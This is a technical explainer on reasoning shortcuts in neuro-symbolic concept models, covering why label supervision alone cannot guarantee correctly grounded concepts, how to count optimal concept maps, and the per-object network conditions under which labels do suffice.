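# Why training data alone cannot rule out reasoning shortcuts in concept models

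## Concept models and how a concept can be learned wrongly

A concept model is a machine-learning model that reaches its answer in two steps. First, a neural network called the concept extractor turns a raw input, such as a dashcam image, into values for a short list of concepts. Concepts are discrete properties that a person could name and check, such as "a pedestrian is present". An inference layer then computes the final answer, called the label, from those values. In most research on concept models, the inference layer applies rules that people wrote in advance and assume to be correct. Researchers call these rules prior knowledge, and they call a concept extractor combined with them a neuro-symbolic predictor.

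The division of labour makes sense because nobody can write down rules for recognising a pedestrian in an array of pixels, but a network can learn to do it, whereas traffic law already exists as rules. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) credit the design with four benefits in their survey of the field, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. It can match ordinary networks on complex inputs, its labels comply with the rules, its concepts can be reused in other tasks, and people can inspect how it reached a decision. Reuse and inspection both depend on the concepts matching their names.

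Training usually does not check that. Annotating each concept in each image is expensive, so developers tend to supply only the labels, without the true concepts (the values that actually hold in the input). A network may then learn a misgrounding, a concept that activates on something other than what it is named for. If the model still predicts every training label correctly, the misgrounding is a reasoning shortcut.

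### How labels train the concepts

Write x for the input, y for a label and c for one complete combination of concept values. A probabilistic predictor computes

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c) · p(c | x)

The extractor gives p(c | x), and the rules give p(y | c), which is 1 if the combination c leads to the label y and 0 otherwise. The probability of a label is the total probability of all the combinations that lead to it. Training adjusts the extractor to maximize the probability of the correct labels, but the objective does not depend on how that probability is divided among the combinations.

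Four designs account for most of the research on reasoning shortcuts, and they differ in where the rules enter. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced a programming language of the same name that computes the sum above exactly and compiles the rules into a circuit to keep the computation manageable. With the semantic loss, a network outputs concepts and labels side by side, and a training penalty grows as the extractor puts less probability on combinations that fit the correct label. The rules play no part after training, so a prediction can break them. Logic Tensor Networks translate the rules into fuzzy logic, in which a statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and training raises the degree to which the predicted concepts and the correct label satisfy the rules. Abductive learning searches the combinations that yield the correct label for the one nearest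 to the extractor's current guess, then trains the extractor on it as though it were an annotation. These differences matter while the extractor is uncertain, because they change how training corrects it. The survey by Marconato and colleagues explains that once the extractor puts all its probability on one combination, all four designs give the label that ordinary logic would give (for the semantic loss, provided training has brought the penalty to zero). For example, an extractor that is certain of a 2 and a 3 produces the sum 5 under any of them. A confident misgrounding that satisfies one design therefore satisfies the others too.

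### The driving example

The survey illustrates the problem with a simplified version of BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes paired with the actions open to the vehicle. The simplified version has three yes/no concepts: green light, red light and pedestrian. The car goes if the green light is on, the red light is off and no pedestrian is present, and otherwise stops. Of the eight possible combinations, one leads to "go" and seven to "stop".

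Suppose the extractor independently assigns an image probabilities of 0.1 for a green light, 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. The probability of "go" is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.008, which leaves 0.992 for "stop". If the correct label is "stop", training will barely change the extractor, whether the 0.9 came from a red light or from a pedestrian. A "go" label is far more informative because only one combination of concepts can produce it.

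An extractor could recognise green lights correctly, turn on its red-light concept whenever the image contains a red light or a pedestrian, and never turn on its pedestrian concept.

| True concepts present | Correct label | Concepts the extractor outputs | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | stop | none | stop |
| pedestrian | stop | red | stop |
| red | stop | red | stop |
| red, pedestrian | stop | red | stop |
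| green | go | green | go |
| green, pedestrian | stop | green, red | stop |
| green, red | stop | green, red | stop |
| green, red, pedestrian | stop | green, red | stop |

The two label columns agree in every row. The data is exhaustive, since the rows cover every combination of true concepts, and every label is correct. Even with this data, the extractor gives each correct label probability 1, the best possible training score. The extractor's concept map, written α, is the function that takes each combination of true concepts to the learned combination. If an extractor has learned every concept correctly, α leaves every combination unchanged.

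The mechanism is easiest to see in abductive learning. Given an image with a pedestrian and no lights, the extractor predicts "red light". That prediction already yields "stop", so the search for the nearest suitable combination returns it unchanged, and the next round of training reinforces the mistake. The rule treats red lights and pedestrians alike, so an extractor that swapped the two names would also score just as well. The next section covers how many such alternatives a task admits and the proof that labels cannot exclude them.

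### What a wrong concept damages

According to the survey, a reasoning shortcut does no harm on the task it was learned for if the user needs only accurate labels that obey the rules. It causes harm when people use the concepts for something else.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, describe what could happen if engineers moved the trained extractor into an autonomous ambulance with an additional rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency. If a person steps into the road during an emergency, the extractor outputs "red light, no pedestrian", and the rules let the ambulance drive on. The new rule is correct, and the extractor does exactly what it did in training, where it never caused an error.

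Wrongly learned concepts make a model's explanations unreliable even when the model is used only for its original task. When the car stops for a pedestrian, the inference layer traces the decision to a red light, although the image may contain no light at all. The decision is correct, but an engineer who relied on the false explanation would investigate the wrong cause.

Reasoning shortcuts can also undermine formal verification, though less obviously. Engineers use automated reasoning to prove that a network has some property, for instance that the vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road. They state the property in terms of concepts that a trained extractor defines. The extractor in the table never activates the pedestrian concept, so the property holds trivially and could be proved even for the ambulance that drives at people.

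### How this differs from an ordinary shortcut

In machine learning, "shortcut" already referred to a model's use of a spurious correlation, a regularity in the training sample with no causal bearing on the answer. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues cite watermarks, background pixels and text printed on X-ray scans as examples. If most scans of sick patients in a sample carry one hospital's stamp, a classifier can do well by looking for the stamp. In principle, adding enough scans of healthy patients with the stamp and sick patients without it fixes the problem, because the classifier then makes mistakes on its training set, which training corrects.

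That cure cannot help in the driving example, where all eight combinations can already appear equally often. The extractor responds to real pedestrians, who are a reason to stop, but the name attached to that response is wrong. More balanced data would only add images on which the predicted label was already correct.

The boundary between the two kinds of failure is not sharp. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning shortcuts can also come from gaps in the data, and filling those gaps then removes some of them. The two kinds also look alike, because accuracy on familiar data reveals neither and both tend to surface when conditions change. Reasoning shortcuts differ in that some of them survive complete and perfectly balanced data.

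### The early expectation and the first observations

For some years, researchers mostly expected a model with correct rules to learn correct concepts too. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) describes this as the field's loose consensus, with bad concepts regarded as "learning artifacts". Researchers had decent reasons to expect this. In ordinary logic programming, a symbol means what the programmer intends, so the question of whether its name matches its meaning hardly arises. Rules also exclude many wrong concepts. For example, a network that read every 3 as a 7, and every other digit correctly, would get many sums wrong.

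Early results were also encouraging. Manhaeve and colleagues trained a digit classifier on pairs of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and gave it only the sum of each pair. They expected that the resulting network could be "reused for arbitrary tasks involving digits". A longer account of the system, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), supports this expectation for addition. The developers applied the network trained on single-digit sums to sums of two-digit numbers, with no further training. It got 93.4% of them right, compared with 95.2% for a network trained on the two-digit task itself. A network that had learned the wrong digits could not have done this. It helped that the same network classifies each digit separately, and a later section examines how much that restriction contributes.

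The same account also contains some of the first evidence that a network can satisfy a rule while learning the wrong concepts. In one experiment, each example consisted of three digit images, and the only information given was that the third digit equalled the sum of the first two. The network soon read every image as 0, which always satisfies the rule because 0 + 0 = 0. This is a reasoning shortcut, though the name did not yet exist. The developers countered it with an extra training term that rewards variety in the network's outputs across a batch. With this term weighted at 2, the network still read every image as 0. At 4 it sometimes found the right digits, and at 8 it found them consistently.

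Another experiment used pictures of two coins, each picture labelled "same" or "different". Two networks had to learn to call heads or tails, one per coin. The developers foresaw four solutions that would fit the labels equally well, because either network could settle on either coin and the pair could agree on an inverted meaning of "heads". Out of 100 runs, 11 reached the intended solution, 33 reached one of the alternatives and 56 reached none. Those 56 runs are failures of optimisation and are not evidence about shortcuts. Of the 44 runs that solved the task, exactly a quarter reached the intended solution, as would be expected from choosing among the four at random. Adding ten examples that also stated heads or tails for one of the coins brought 92% of runs to the intended solution.

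The evidence from a simplified poker game is harder to classify. The labels gave the chances of winning, losing or drawing. In 4 of 10 runs the network confused the cards, such as by swapping queens and aces or by reading both queens and kings as kings. The developers counted these runs as not having converged. The confusions would be reasoning shortcuts only if the network had still predicted the chances correctly.

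SATNet is a network layer that learns logical rules as well as applying them. Its designers reported that it solved 63.2% of test Sudoku puzzles from images of the digits. Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, found that the training code leaked the digit labels to the image network, because the loss also covered the cells already filled in. When they removed the leak, accuracy fell to 0% on both training and test puzzles over ten runs, and the image network never classified digits better than chance. SATNet still scored 97.6% on puzzles given as symbols instead of images.

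This was a precursor of the problem rather than a reasoning shortcut, because the system got the labels wrong as well as the concepts. It did show that passing a training signal through a logic layer does not guarantee that images are matched to the right symbols. Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, fixed this failure by first pre-training the system on unlabelled images, and reached full accuracy without leaked labels. Someone who regarded bad concepts as learning artifacts could reasonably have taken this result as support for that view.

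The term "reasoning shortcut" comes from Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*. They studied models that learn a series of tasks and must not forget the earlier ones. Where the tasks did not allow shortcuts, rules helped a great deal. On a series of digit sums, DeepProbLog combined with a method that replays old examples reached 68% label accuracy across all tasks. A concept model without the rules reached 19% with the same replay method, even though it had concept annotations for 10% of its examples.

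They then built a pair of tasks that did allow a reasoning shortcut. The first contained only four sums: 0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8. Each adds one of the digits 0, 2 and 4 to one of the digits 6 and 8. A network can therefore read 0, 2 and 4 as one too high and 6 and 8 as one too low, and the errors cancel in every sum. The second task contained sums of odd digits. Without concept annotations, the trained models were right on only about 10% of new combinations, such as an even digit plus an odd one.

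Marconato and colleagues also explained why such failures need not be accidents of training. They proved that a model reaches the best possible training score whenever its concepts yield the correct label on every example. The misread digits meet that condition just as the correct ones do, so a better optimiser would have had no training error left to reduce.

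## The case that no set of labelled examples is enough

The driving example contains one wrong extractor that cannot be detected from labels. Marconato and various co-authors have argued since 2023 that the problem is general. If nothing restricts the extractor and two concept combinations lead to the same label, a wrong extractor can score exactly as well as the correct one on any number of labelled examples. The proof is only a few lines long, and it leads to a way of counting the wrong solutions that a task allows.

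### The assumptions

In the proof, each image x shows a true combination of concepts, g. The correct extractor, f*, maps x to g, and the rules, β, map g to the label y = β(g). The model being trained has its own extractor, f, and applies the same rules β to the output of f.

In their survey, Marconato and colleagues make three assumptions about this process. Completeness requires the label to depend on the image only through the concepts and always to follow the rules. It would fail if drivers in the dataset sometimes stopped for a siren, which none of the three driving concepts covers. Extrapolability requires each image to determine its true concepts, so a pedestrian hidden in thick fog would violate it. Determinism requires each combination of concepts to lead to exactly one label, as addition does. The proof that labels cannot determine the concepts needs only completeness. The other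 two make it possible to count the alternatives.

Marconato and colleagues describe the images in more detail in an earlier version of the theory, *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. They assume that an invertible function generates each image from its concepts and its style. Style covers whatever changes the image but not the label, such as the handwriting of a digit. Because the function is invertible, a good enough extractor could always recover the concepts from the image.

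The remaining assumptions are that the extractor can be any function from images to concepts, the training data are unlimited, and training reaches the best possible score. Most of the assumptions favour the learner, which has correct rules, recoverable concepts and unlimited examples. If the labels do not determine the concepts even under these conditions, the labels in a smaller or messier dataset will not either. The exception is the unrestricted extractor, which makes the learner's task harder because it can represent every wrong mapping from images to concepts as well as the right one.

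### When a model is optimal

Training maximizes the average log-probability that the model gives to the correct label. With unlimited data, this average splits into two parts:

E[log p_f(y | x)] = −E[KL(p*(y | x) ‖ p_f(y | x))] − E[H(p*(y | x))]

Here E is the average over all images, p* gives the true label probabilities and p_f gives the model's. H is the entropy of the labels, which measures how unpredictable they are even to someone who has seen the image. It does not depend on the model, so training cannot change it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same.

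A model f therefore reaches the best score if and only if its label probabilities match the true ones, β(f(x)) = β(f*(x)), on every image (strictly, on all images except a set with probability zero). When the labels contain no noise, H is zero and the best possible average is log 1 = 0. Marconato and colleagues proved this result for a fixed training set in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, and the argument here extends it to unlimited data. The next step uses the fact that the learned concepts enter the condition only after β has turned them into a label.

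### A wrong extractor with a perfect score

Suppose that two different combinations, a and b, both lead to the label y, and that some images in the data show a. Let f be an extractor that outputs b on the images showing a and agrees with f* on all others. The model labels the images showing a correctly because β(b) = y, and it labels the rest correctly because f matches f* there. The model therefore meets the optimality condition on every image, but f is wrong on every image that shows a.

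In the driving example, a could be "pedestrian only" and b "red light only". An extractor that makes only this substitution and gets the other seven combinations right is already a reasoning shortcut. The extractor in the earlier table makes several such substitutions.

More data cannot separate f from f*, because the two extractors lead to the same label probabilities, and therefore the same loss, on every image. The loss on a dataset is the sum of the losses on its examples, so it is the same for both extractors however many images the dataset contains. Balancing the dataset or giving difficult images more weight keeps the totals equal, because each image's loss is multiplied by the same factor for both extractors. Mislabelled examples raise the loss equally for both extractors, and removing them lowers it equally.

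Updating by Bayes' rule does not break the tie either. Suppose an engineer starts out 60% confident in the correct extractor and 40% confident in the wrong one. Each labelled image is equally probable under both, so the odds remain 60 to 40 after any number of images. Only information that the labels do not contain can change the odds.

The argument does not apply to a task in which each label comes from only one combination of concept values. The survey contrasts two tasks, each with two concepts, C₁ and C₂, that can be 1 (yes) or 0 (no). If the label is 2C₁ + C₂, the four combinations produce the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3, so a model with correct labels must also have correct concepts. If the label is "C₁ or C₂", three of the four combinations share the label "true", so a model can mistake any of the three for another and still predict the correct label.

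A task of the safe kind needs at least as many possible label values as there are combinations of concept values. Twenty yes/no concepts have more than a million combinations, so the label would need more than a million possible values. Each value would identify every concept in the image, so the label would amount to a concept annotation. Marconato and colleagues point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* that real tasks seldom meet this condition.

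### Counting the optimal concept maps

The proof produces one wrong extractor at a time. Counting all the wrong extractors a task allows is no use, because an unrestricted extractor can treat each image differently and there are infinitely many ways to do so. The theory relies on counting concept maps instead, because each map α is a finite table like the eight-row one for the driving example, with α(g) as the learned combination in the row for g.

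Marconato and colleagues use a lemma to justify moving from extractors to tables. Each table corresponds to exactly one extractor that treats all images with the same true concepts alike, and the extractor is optimal exactly when the table is. This is because the model's average probability for the correct label, over all images that show g, can equal 1 only if the probability is 1 on practically every one of them. Averaging over details such as handwriting or weather therefore loses nothing that matters to the training score.

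Their counting theorem then takes a simple form:

number of optimal maps = Σ_α 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data}

The sum runs over all the maps that the extractor can represent. The indicator 1{…} equals 1 if the map leads to the correct label for every combination in the training data, and 0 otherwise. The correct map always meets this condition, so the count is at least 1, and every other map counted is a reasoning shortcut. (The survey subtracts 1 to count only the shortcuts.) The count is the same for all four designs described earlier, because they agree whenever an extractor is certain of its concepts. Computing it requires no training, only the rules, the combinations in the data and the set of maps the extractor can represent.

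For exhaustive data and an unrestricted extractor, the sum reduces to a product. Let C_y be the set of combinations that lead to label y, and |C_y| the number of combinations in it. A map is optimal if it sends each member of C_y to some member of C_y. Each member has |C_y| possible destinations, and the choice for one does not affect the choice for another, so there are |C_y|^|C_y| ways to fill in the rows for label y. Multiplying over the labels gives

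number of optimal maps = Π_y |C_y|^|C_y|

In the driving example, seven combinations lead to "stop" and one to "go". There are 8^8, or about 16.8 million, ways to fill in the table if the labels are ignored. A full set of labels excludes about 95% of them, leaving 7^7 × 1^1 = 823,543 optimal maps, only one of which is correct. All of these maps get the "go" combination right, because no other combination leads to that label. But a map picked at random from them would, on average, get only one of the seven "stop" combinations right.

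The smallest example in the literature is XOR, where the concepts are two bits and the label is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Each label has two combinations of bits, so there are 2² × 2² = 16 optimal maps, and 15 of them are wrong. One wrong map flips both bits. Another sends 00 and 11 to 00, and sends 01 and 10 to 01. The first learned bit is then always 0, and the second is 1 exactly when the true bits differ. The network has already computed the label and stored it as the second concept, so the rules only copy it to the output.

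The same trick works in any task with an unrestricted extractor. An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label, and the extractor outputs one fixed combination of concepts that gives that label. In the driving example, the extractor could output "red light" for every image on which the car must stop. Any accurate label classifier can become an optimal extractor this way, even one with no internal representation of pedestrians.

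The number of maps that fit the labels becomes enormous when a network takes both images at once and outputs both digits. There are 100 pairs of digits and 19 possible sums. A sum y can arise from n = y + 1 pairs if it is at most 9, and from n = 19 − y pairs if it is larger. The network can read each of these n pairs as any of the n and still get the sum right, which gives n^n maps for that sum. Multiplying over all 19 sums gives about 4.7 × 10^78 maps. Addition is stricter than the traffic rule and excludes all but about one in 2 × 10^121 of the possible maps, but a network that reads every pair with sum 9 as a 0 and a 9 would still get all those sums right.

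| Task | Concept combinations | Combinations per label | Optimal maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2C₁ + C₂ | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| XOR of two bits | 4 | 2, 2 | 16 |
| C₁ or C₂ | 4 | 1, 3 | 27 |
| Parity of three bits | 8 | 4, 4 | 65,536 |
| Simplified driving | 8 | 1, 7 | 823,543 |
| Sum of two digits, read jointly | 100 | from 1 to 10 | about 4.7 × 10^78 |

In the parity task, the label is whether the number of 1s among three bits is odd. Like the driving task, it has eight combinations and two labels, but it has fewer than a tenth as many optimal maps because its combinations are split evenly between the labels. The number of optimal maps is highest when one label covers most of the combinations. It also grows quickly as concepts are added. If the driving example had a fourth concept, "cyclist", as another reason to stop, then 15 of the 16 combinations would lead to "stop", and the count would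 rise to 15^15, or about 4.4 × 10^17.

For the full version of BDD-OIA, which has 21 concepts and four possible actions, Marconato and colleagues counted the maps separately for the concepts that govern driving on or stopping, those for left turns and those for right turns. The product of the three counts has more than 900 digits.

None of these numbers is a probability. The argument shows that wrong maps can be optimal but, as Marconato and colleagues state in their survey, it does not prove that a network must learn one. The correct map is always optimal too, and training may well reach it. Which map a network learns depends on its architecture, starting weights and the course of optimisation, and there is no reason to expect these to favour all maps equally. Many of the 823,543 driving maps are bizarre. One maps an empty road with no light showing to both a red light and a pedestrian.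 A network may almost never learn that map, while merging pedestrians with red lights seems a much more natural mistake.

The count is also a poor measure of harm. It gives the same weight to a map that gets one rare combination wrong as to a map that gets all seven wrong, and a model can still go badly wrong on a task with only two optimal maps if training happens to favour the wrong one. Experiments are needed to measure how often networks learn shortcuts in practice.

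### What new data can and cannot rule out

The counting theorem imposes a condition only for combinations that occur in the training data. The map can send any other combination anywhere, so adding data helps if it includes new combinations.

In the driving example, an extractor with no data has eight options for each of the eight combinations. The first image of a "stop" combination reduces its options from eight to seven, while the first image of the "go" combination reduces its options from eight to one. The "go" images reduce the total count by a factor of eight, while all seven "stop" combinations together reduce it by a factor of only about 2.5. If the dataset lacks one "stop" combination, the count is 7^6 × 8 = 941,192. Supplying the missing combination lowers it to 823,543. Further images don't lower it any more, because they only repeat conditions already in force.

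Coverage achieves much more when the extractor reads each part of the input separately. The survey gives the example of a network that reads one digit at a time and has only two kinds of training example, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The network can read the image of a 4 as any digit from 0 to 9, as long as it reads the 5 as the digit that brings the sum to 9, which gives 10 possibilities. It can likewise read the 3 as any digit from 0 to 5, which gives 6 possibilities, so 60 maps fit the data. One of them maps 4 to 3, 5 to 6, 3 to 1 and 2 to 4.

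If we add the example 5 + 5 = 10, the network must read both images of a 5 as 5, because it has to read them alike. Then 4 + 5 = 9 forces it to read the 4 correctly. Six maps remain, which differ in how they read the 2 and the 3. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 determines the 3, and 3 + 2 = 5 then determines the 2. The only map left reads all four digits in the data correctly.

The two new sums succeed because they reuse digits from the old ones. Each example is an equation whose unknowns are the network's readings of the digits, so equations that share an unknown constrain each other. An unrestricted extractor that reads both digits jointly has no shared unknowns. Its reading of the pair 5 and 5 doesn't constrain its reading of the pair 4 and 5, so each new pair can determine at most its own reading. According to the survey, He and Li (2025) reached the same criterion by treating the examples as a system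 of constraints, and showed that labels are sufficient exactly when the system has one solution.

For the same reason, the choice of examples can matter more than their number. *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares two datasets of one example each. The example 0 + 0 = 0 settles how to read a 0, since no other pair of digits has the sum 0. But the example 0 + 1 = 1 doesn't settle which image is the 0 and which is the 1, and neither would a million more images of a 0 next to a 1, in every style of handwriting.

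People commonly use "more data" to mean either new images of familiar combinations or new combinations. New images of familiar combinations teach a network to cope with unfamiliar handwriting or weather and improve its labels, but they do not change the count. New combinations can reduce the count until coverage is complete. The standard training set for the digit sum has 42,000 examples and already covers all 100 pairs of digits, so adding examples cannot reduce the count any further for that task.

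If the training data do not cover every combination of concepts, a network can also learn the right concepts for the combinations it was trained on but get the concepts wrong in a new one. The survey counts this as a reasoning shortcut too, because the concept map is wrong for some combinations. Data covering every combination would rule out this failure, but they are hard to obtain. The 21 yes/no concepts in the full BDD-OIA dataset have about two million possible combinations. The rules exclude many of these as contradictory, but the 16,000 training images can still show only a small fraction of the rest.

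### Mixtures of maps

The maps counted so far are deterministic: each sends every true combination to a single learned one. A real extractor outputs probabilities and can split them among several combinations. It can also be inconsistent, for example by mistaking pedestrians for red lights in daylight but recognising them at night. Its output for each image then has no uncertainty, but its behaviour over all images with pedestrians is a mixture of two maps.

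In designs that compute label probabilities by adding up the probabilities of concept combinations, as DeepProbLog does, any mixture of optimal maps is also optimal. If two maps each give the correct label probability 1, a mixture with weights λ and 1 − λ gives it λ × 1 + (1 − λ) × 1 = 1. A task with two optimal maps therefore has infinitely many optimal mixtures. Marconato and colleagues proved the converse under their assumptions: every optimum is a mixture of deterministic optima. An extractor that gives the correct label probability 1 puts no probability on combinations that lead to a different label, so every combination it uses must belong to some optimal map.

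Some designs cannot represent every mixture. DeepProbLog, for example, usually predicts each concept independently. Suppose an image shows a green light and a pedestrian, and the extractor gives "green light" probability 1 but is split evenly between "red light" and "pedestrian" as the other concept. A true mixture would put half its probability on each of those two combinations, so "stop" would get probability 1. An extractor that independently gives "red light" and "pedestrian" probability 0.5 each also gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that neither is present, which would mean "go". The correct label then gets only 0.75, so training would push the extractor away from these probabilities.

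Fuzzy logic has a similar effect in Logic Tensor Networks. By default, the degree of truth of "A or B" is a + b − ab, where a and b are the degrees of truth of A and B. When both are 0.5, the result is again 0.75, so an even mixture of two perfect solutions is not itself a perfect solution.

Because there are infinitely many mixtures, a developer might worry that some wrong mixture will still be optimal after every wrong deterministic map has been eliminated. The survey by Marconato and colleagues answers this worry with a condition called extremality, taken from Bortolotti and colleagues (2025). The condition concerns an extractor that divides its probability between two combinations that lead to different labels. Extremality holds if every label then gets less probability than the likelier of the two labels would get from its own combination alone. In DeepProbLog, for example, an extractor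 that puts 70% on the digits 0 and 1 and 30% on the digits 0 and 2 gives the sum 1 a probability of 0.7, whereas full certainty about 0 and 1 would give it a probability of 1.

If extremality and the three assumptions about the data hold, and the correct map is the only optimal deterministic map, then every optimal model has the correct extractor. The concepts are then identifiable, which means the training objective determines them uniquely. DeepProbLog and the semantic loss satisfy extremality, and Logic Tensor Networks do so with suitable fuzzy operators.

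Without the extremality condition, an inference layer could give probability 1 to the label of whichever combination the extractor considers most likely. An extractor that put 70% on the correct combination and 30% on a wrong one would then get a perfect score, and the training loss would not penalise the 30%. Extremality excludes such a layer. When it holds, a developer can concentrate on the finite list of deterministic maps, because eliminating the wrong ones also eliminates the wrong mixtures.

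The guarantee also requires each combination of concepts to determine the label. Suppose that drivers who face a certain combination stop half of the time. An extractor could match those labels by splitting its probability evenly between a combination that always means "stop" and one that always means "go". Neither combination would fit the labels by itself, so this optimum is not a mixture of optimal maps and the count would not include it. Marconato and colleagues note that such optima may even be the only ones.

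### How wrong the concepts can be

Counting maps shows how many wrong solutions exist but says nothing about how far their concepts are from the truth. Yang and colleagues approached the problem through statistical learning theory, which studies how large a model's error can be. They compare two averages:

label risk = −E[log p(y | x)]

concept risk = −E[log p(g | x)]

The label risk is small when the model gives high probability to the correct label, and the concept risk is small when it gives high probability to the true combination. The true combination always leads to the correct label, so the model gives the label at least as much probability as the combination. The concept risk is therefore never below the label risk when both are averaged over the same images. Yang and colleagues call the difference the shortcut risk, using the label risk on the training set because that is what training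 minimises.

They also define the knowledge complexity, a measure of how informative the rules are. It is the average number of concept combinations that a label rules out. With C combinations in total, the highest useful value is C − 1, reached when every label in the data leaves only one combination possible. In the driving example, "go" rules out seven combinations and "stop" rules out one. If all eight combinations are equally common, the complexity is (1/8) × 7 + (7/8) × 1 = 1.75, far below the maximum of 7. If half of the images have the label "go", it rises to 4.

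The complexity thus depends on the data as well as the rules. A dataset that contained only "go" images would have the maximum complexity of 7, and a model with perfect labels on it would also have perfect concepts on it. But such a model would be of little use, because its training data would include no pedestrians. When complexity is high, perfect labels guarantee correct concepts only on images like those in the data.

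Yang and colleagues proved that when the complexity is below C − 1, an unrestricted extractor can have zero label risk and an arbitrarily large concept risk. Complexity below C − 1 means that some label in the data fits at least two combinations. On images with that label, the extractor can give the true combination probability ε and another combination with the same label probability 1 − ε. The label still gets probability 1. The concept loss on such an image is −ln ε, which is about 4.6 when ε is one in a hundred and 13.8 when it is one in a million, and grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

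"Unbounded" refers only to the logarithmic scale, on which confident errors incur an unlimited penalty. The share of images that an extractor misreads cannot exceed 100%. The proof by Yang and colleagues describes an extractor that is wrong on all inputs, but the theorem does not require one, and some tasks do not allow one. In the driving example, any extractor with zero label risk must read the "go" images correctly, so if all eight combinations are equally common, it can misread at most seven images in eight.

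Like the counting theorem, this analysis does not estimate how likely training is to find a bad extractor. Yang and colleagues do show, however, that the complexity measured on a sample approaches its true value as the sample grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. For eight combinations and 10,000 labelled images, their bound puts the measured value within 0.1 of the true one with 95% confidence. If the true value is 1.75, collecting ten times as many images from the same source will give a better estimate of it but will not make the labels any less ambiguous.

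## The case that labels suffice once the task, the network or the training objective is restricted

The proof that labels cannot determine the concepts assumes that the extractor can be any function from images to concepts and that training rewards only correct labels. Developers can change both conditions. A network that reads one digit at a time cannot represent most of the wrong functions, and an extra term in the training objective can penalise some of the rest. In some tasks only the correct function remains, so labels are enough to determine the concepts.

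### One network for every object

In *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) studied inputs made up of k separate objects, such as two images of digits. A per-object extractor, with one network shared across all positions, classifies each object without seeing the others, and the rules turn the k answers into a label. The objects in each training example are drawn independently from the same source.

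Their guarantee depends on a property of the rules called k-unambiguity. It concerns only the examples in which all k objects have the same value. The rules β are k-unambiguous if two such examples with different values always have different labels:

β(a, …, a) ≠ β(b, …, b) whenever a ≠ b

Digit addition has this property because each digit g gives a different sum g + g = 2g. If the shared network maps a 3 to α(3), the correct label for a pair of 3s requires 2α(3) = 6, so α(3) must be 3. The same argument applies to every other digit, so the ten pairs from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9 are enough to exclude every map but the correct one. A shared per-object network therefore has one optimal map for this task, while a network that processes both images jointly has about 4.7 × 10^78.

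Multiplication is also k-unambiguous, since no two digits have the same square, but XOR is not, because 0 and 0 give the same label as 1 and 1.

The absence of equal pairs explains a failure described earlier, in which a network could read 0, 2 and 4 as one too high and 6 and 8 as one too low. A shared network can represent this misreading, which fits the four sums in the training data because no digit is paired with itself. If the digits had been drawn independently, a 4 would soon have been paired with another 4, and the misreading would have given 10 instead of 8.

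### From label errors to concept errors

A real network makes some mistakes, so it matters how many concept errors a small number of label errors can hide. Write r(a→b) for the probability that a randomly drawn object has the value a and the network reads it as b. The concept risk, R_C, is the sum of these probabilities over all pairs of different values. The label risk, R_Y, is the probability of a wrong label. (Both are error rates here, unlike the logarithmic risks of Yang and colleagues.)

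Because the draws are independent, all k objects have the value a and are all misread as b with probability r(a→b)^k. The model then outputs the label for (b, …, b), which k-unambiguity guarantees is wrong. With c possible values there are c(c − 1) kinds of misreading, and the sum of their k-th powers is smallest when the errors are spread evenly. Therefore

R_Y ≥ Σ r(a→b)^k ≥ R_C^k / (c(c − 1))^(k−1)

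so R_C is at most a constant times R_Y^(1/k), which is the form in which Wang and colleagues state the result. If the label risk is zero, the concept risk is zero too. If the rules are not k-unambiguous, they show that a network with no label errors can be wrong about every concept.

The k-th root makes the guarantee weak for networks that are good but imperfect. For pairs of digits the inequality becomes R_C ≤ √(90 R_Y), which allows a network that gets one sum in 10,000 wrong to misread up to 9.5% of digits. The guarantee for addition is much stronger, because changing any one digit always changes the sum, a property Wang and colleagues call 1-unambiguity. A network misreads exactly one digit of a pair with probability 2R_C(1 − R_C), and the sum is then always wrong, so one wrong sum in 10,000 allows only about one misread digit in 20,000. Multiplication is not 1-unambiguous, since 0 ×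 1 = 0 × 2, and a network can misread a digit paired with a 0 without changing the label.

These inequalities lead to a theorem about the amount of data. Suppose a developer wants a concept risk below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. It is enough for training to find a network with no label errors on m examples, where

m ≥ C · (c^(2k−2) / ε^k) · (d · log(6ckd) · log(c^(2k−2) / ε^k) + log(1/δ))

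The Natarajan dimension d measures how many different classifications the family of networks can produce, and C is an unspecified constant. The theorem requires d to be finite and some network in the family to get every label right. Since C is unknown, the formula is mainly useful for showing how the number of examples needed grows. Ignoring the logarithms, halving the tolerated error takes four times as many examples for pairs of objects and sixteen times as many for groups of four. If 1-unambiguity also holds, the leading factor falls to 1/ε for any number of objects, so halving the tolerated error only doubles the number of examples needed.

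Developers don't train networks directly on the number of label errors, because that number provides no useful gradient. Wang and colleagues therefore proved a similar bound for a loss that developers do use, the semantic loss restricted to the few most probable combinations. This bound requires both kinds of unambiguity. Keeping more combinations lowers the training loss but loosens the other terms of the bound.

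### When the condition fails

k-unambiguity is necessary because the guarantee covers every possible source of objects, including one that produces only 3s. If all the images show 3s and a pair of 3s has the same label as a pair of 8s, no amount of data will reveal that a network classifies every 3 as an 8.

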